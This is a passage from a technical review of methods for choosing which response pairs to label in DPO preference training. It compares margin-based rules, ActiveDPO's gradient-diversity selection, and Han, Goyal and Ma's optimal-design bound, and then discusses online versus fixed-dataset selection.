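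This would explain a tie between the two methods, but with GPT-5 judges the selected pairs did clearly worse. The second stage of the rule could be responsible. A pair with an absolute margin of 3 has a gradient weight of 0.05 if the judge agrees with the policy and 0.95 if it disagrees. If the policy's confidence is accurate, the judge agrees 95% of the time and the average weight is 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a pair with a margin of zero. The rule may therefore have used most of its labels on pairs the policy had already learned. In the harmlessness runs with GPT-5-mini, selection also left benchmark accuracy slightly higher for all three models, as one would expect if it changed the policy less.

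The paper tests only this selection rule, on two preference datasets and with models of at most 7 billion parameters. The researchers say that diversity-based methods might work better and their conclusion may not apply to code or long-form reasoning.

### Choosing pairs by the direction of their gradients

Two recent methods with positive results do select for diversity. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) generates new responses with the latest policy in every round, then selects pairs whose margin gradients point in directions that earlier pairs don't cover. Storing full gradients would take too much memory, so it computes them only for a small set of added parameters and compresses each to a few thousand numbers. It also scales every gradient to norm 1 so that response length doesn't determine which pairs it selects. Selecting a pair lowers the value of similar pairs, even within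 the same batch.

Lin and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms earlier selection methods across several models and datasets. The theory behind it applies to very wide, fully connected networks, but they argue that it extends to the transformers they used. Their criterion leaves out p(1 − p), which Kveton and colleagues include in their version of D-optimal design, so a pair's closeness to the boundary does not directly affect whether it is selected.

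Generating responses costs much less than having people compare them, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate many responses per prompt and select which pairs to label. They generate all responses from the reference model and select all pairs before collecting any labels, so this isn't online DPO, but online DPO raises the same question of which of a model's own responses to compare.

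They prove that, with n labels, the shortfall of the trained policy from the best possible one is, up to constant factors, at least and at most

tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n

Here Σ measures how much information the selected pairs give about each direction in the parameters, and I, the policy's Fisher information, measures how much an error in that direction reduces the policy's performance. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose there are two independent directions, and errors in the first reduce performance four times as much. Dividing the labels equally gives 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. Giving two thirds of them to the first direction gives 6 + 3 = 9, so the policy's shortfall is 10% smaller for the same number of labels.

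The best design depends on the final policy, which is unknown in advance, so Han and colleagues substitute the reference model. In simulations, this worked almost as well as using the true solution and better than uniform sampling. Drawing responses according to the reference model's probabilities worked worst, because it kept comparing the same few likely responses. Random pairs in online DPO also follow the model's probabilities, but two long texts from a language model are rarely identical, whereas the simulations used a fixed list of candidates. The result therefore may not contradict the claim that such pairs are hard to beat.

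Han and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large, an older model with under a billion parameters, to write positive film reviews. In one test, they selected 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts. In another, they selected one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both selections gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the reference model than arbitrary pairs. With Pythia-2.8B, selecting 50 or 60% of 160,800 stored Anthropic pairs gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, than an arbitrary subset of the same size.

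These results don't contradict the explanation based on strong pre-training, because GPT-2 and Pythia learned much less from pre-training than current models do. Testing the gradient-based rules with the same models, prompts and judges as *Random Is Hard to Beat* would show whether selection didn't help there because of the newer models or because of the entropy-and-margin rule.

### Why this leaves selection from a fixed dataset open

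With a fixed dataset, a selection rule can use the labels, whereas an online rule has to choose before they exist.

Training on a fixed dataset for several epochs reuses pairs, and some of them may be saturated by the time they come up again. In online DPO, the policy keeps generating new responses, so it trains on pairs it hasn't memorized. A new pair can still have a large margin, because the margin is relative to the original reference model.

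The two settings can also differ in who wrote the responses. Selection could help with a stored dataset such as SAGE's by removing mistakes that the policy would almost never make, but it can't help in this way when the policy writes every response.

SAGE's experiments also used long mathematical solutions with checked answers, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* used general prompts, subjective preferences and a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens. The selection rules differ too. The online rule favors pairs with large absolute margins before they are labelled, so it mostly selects pairs on which the judge will agree with the policy. SAGE would rank the pairs on which they agree last.
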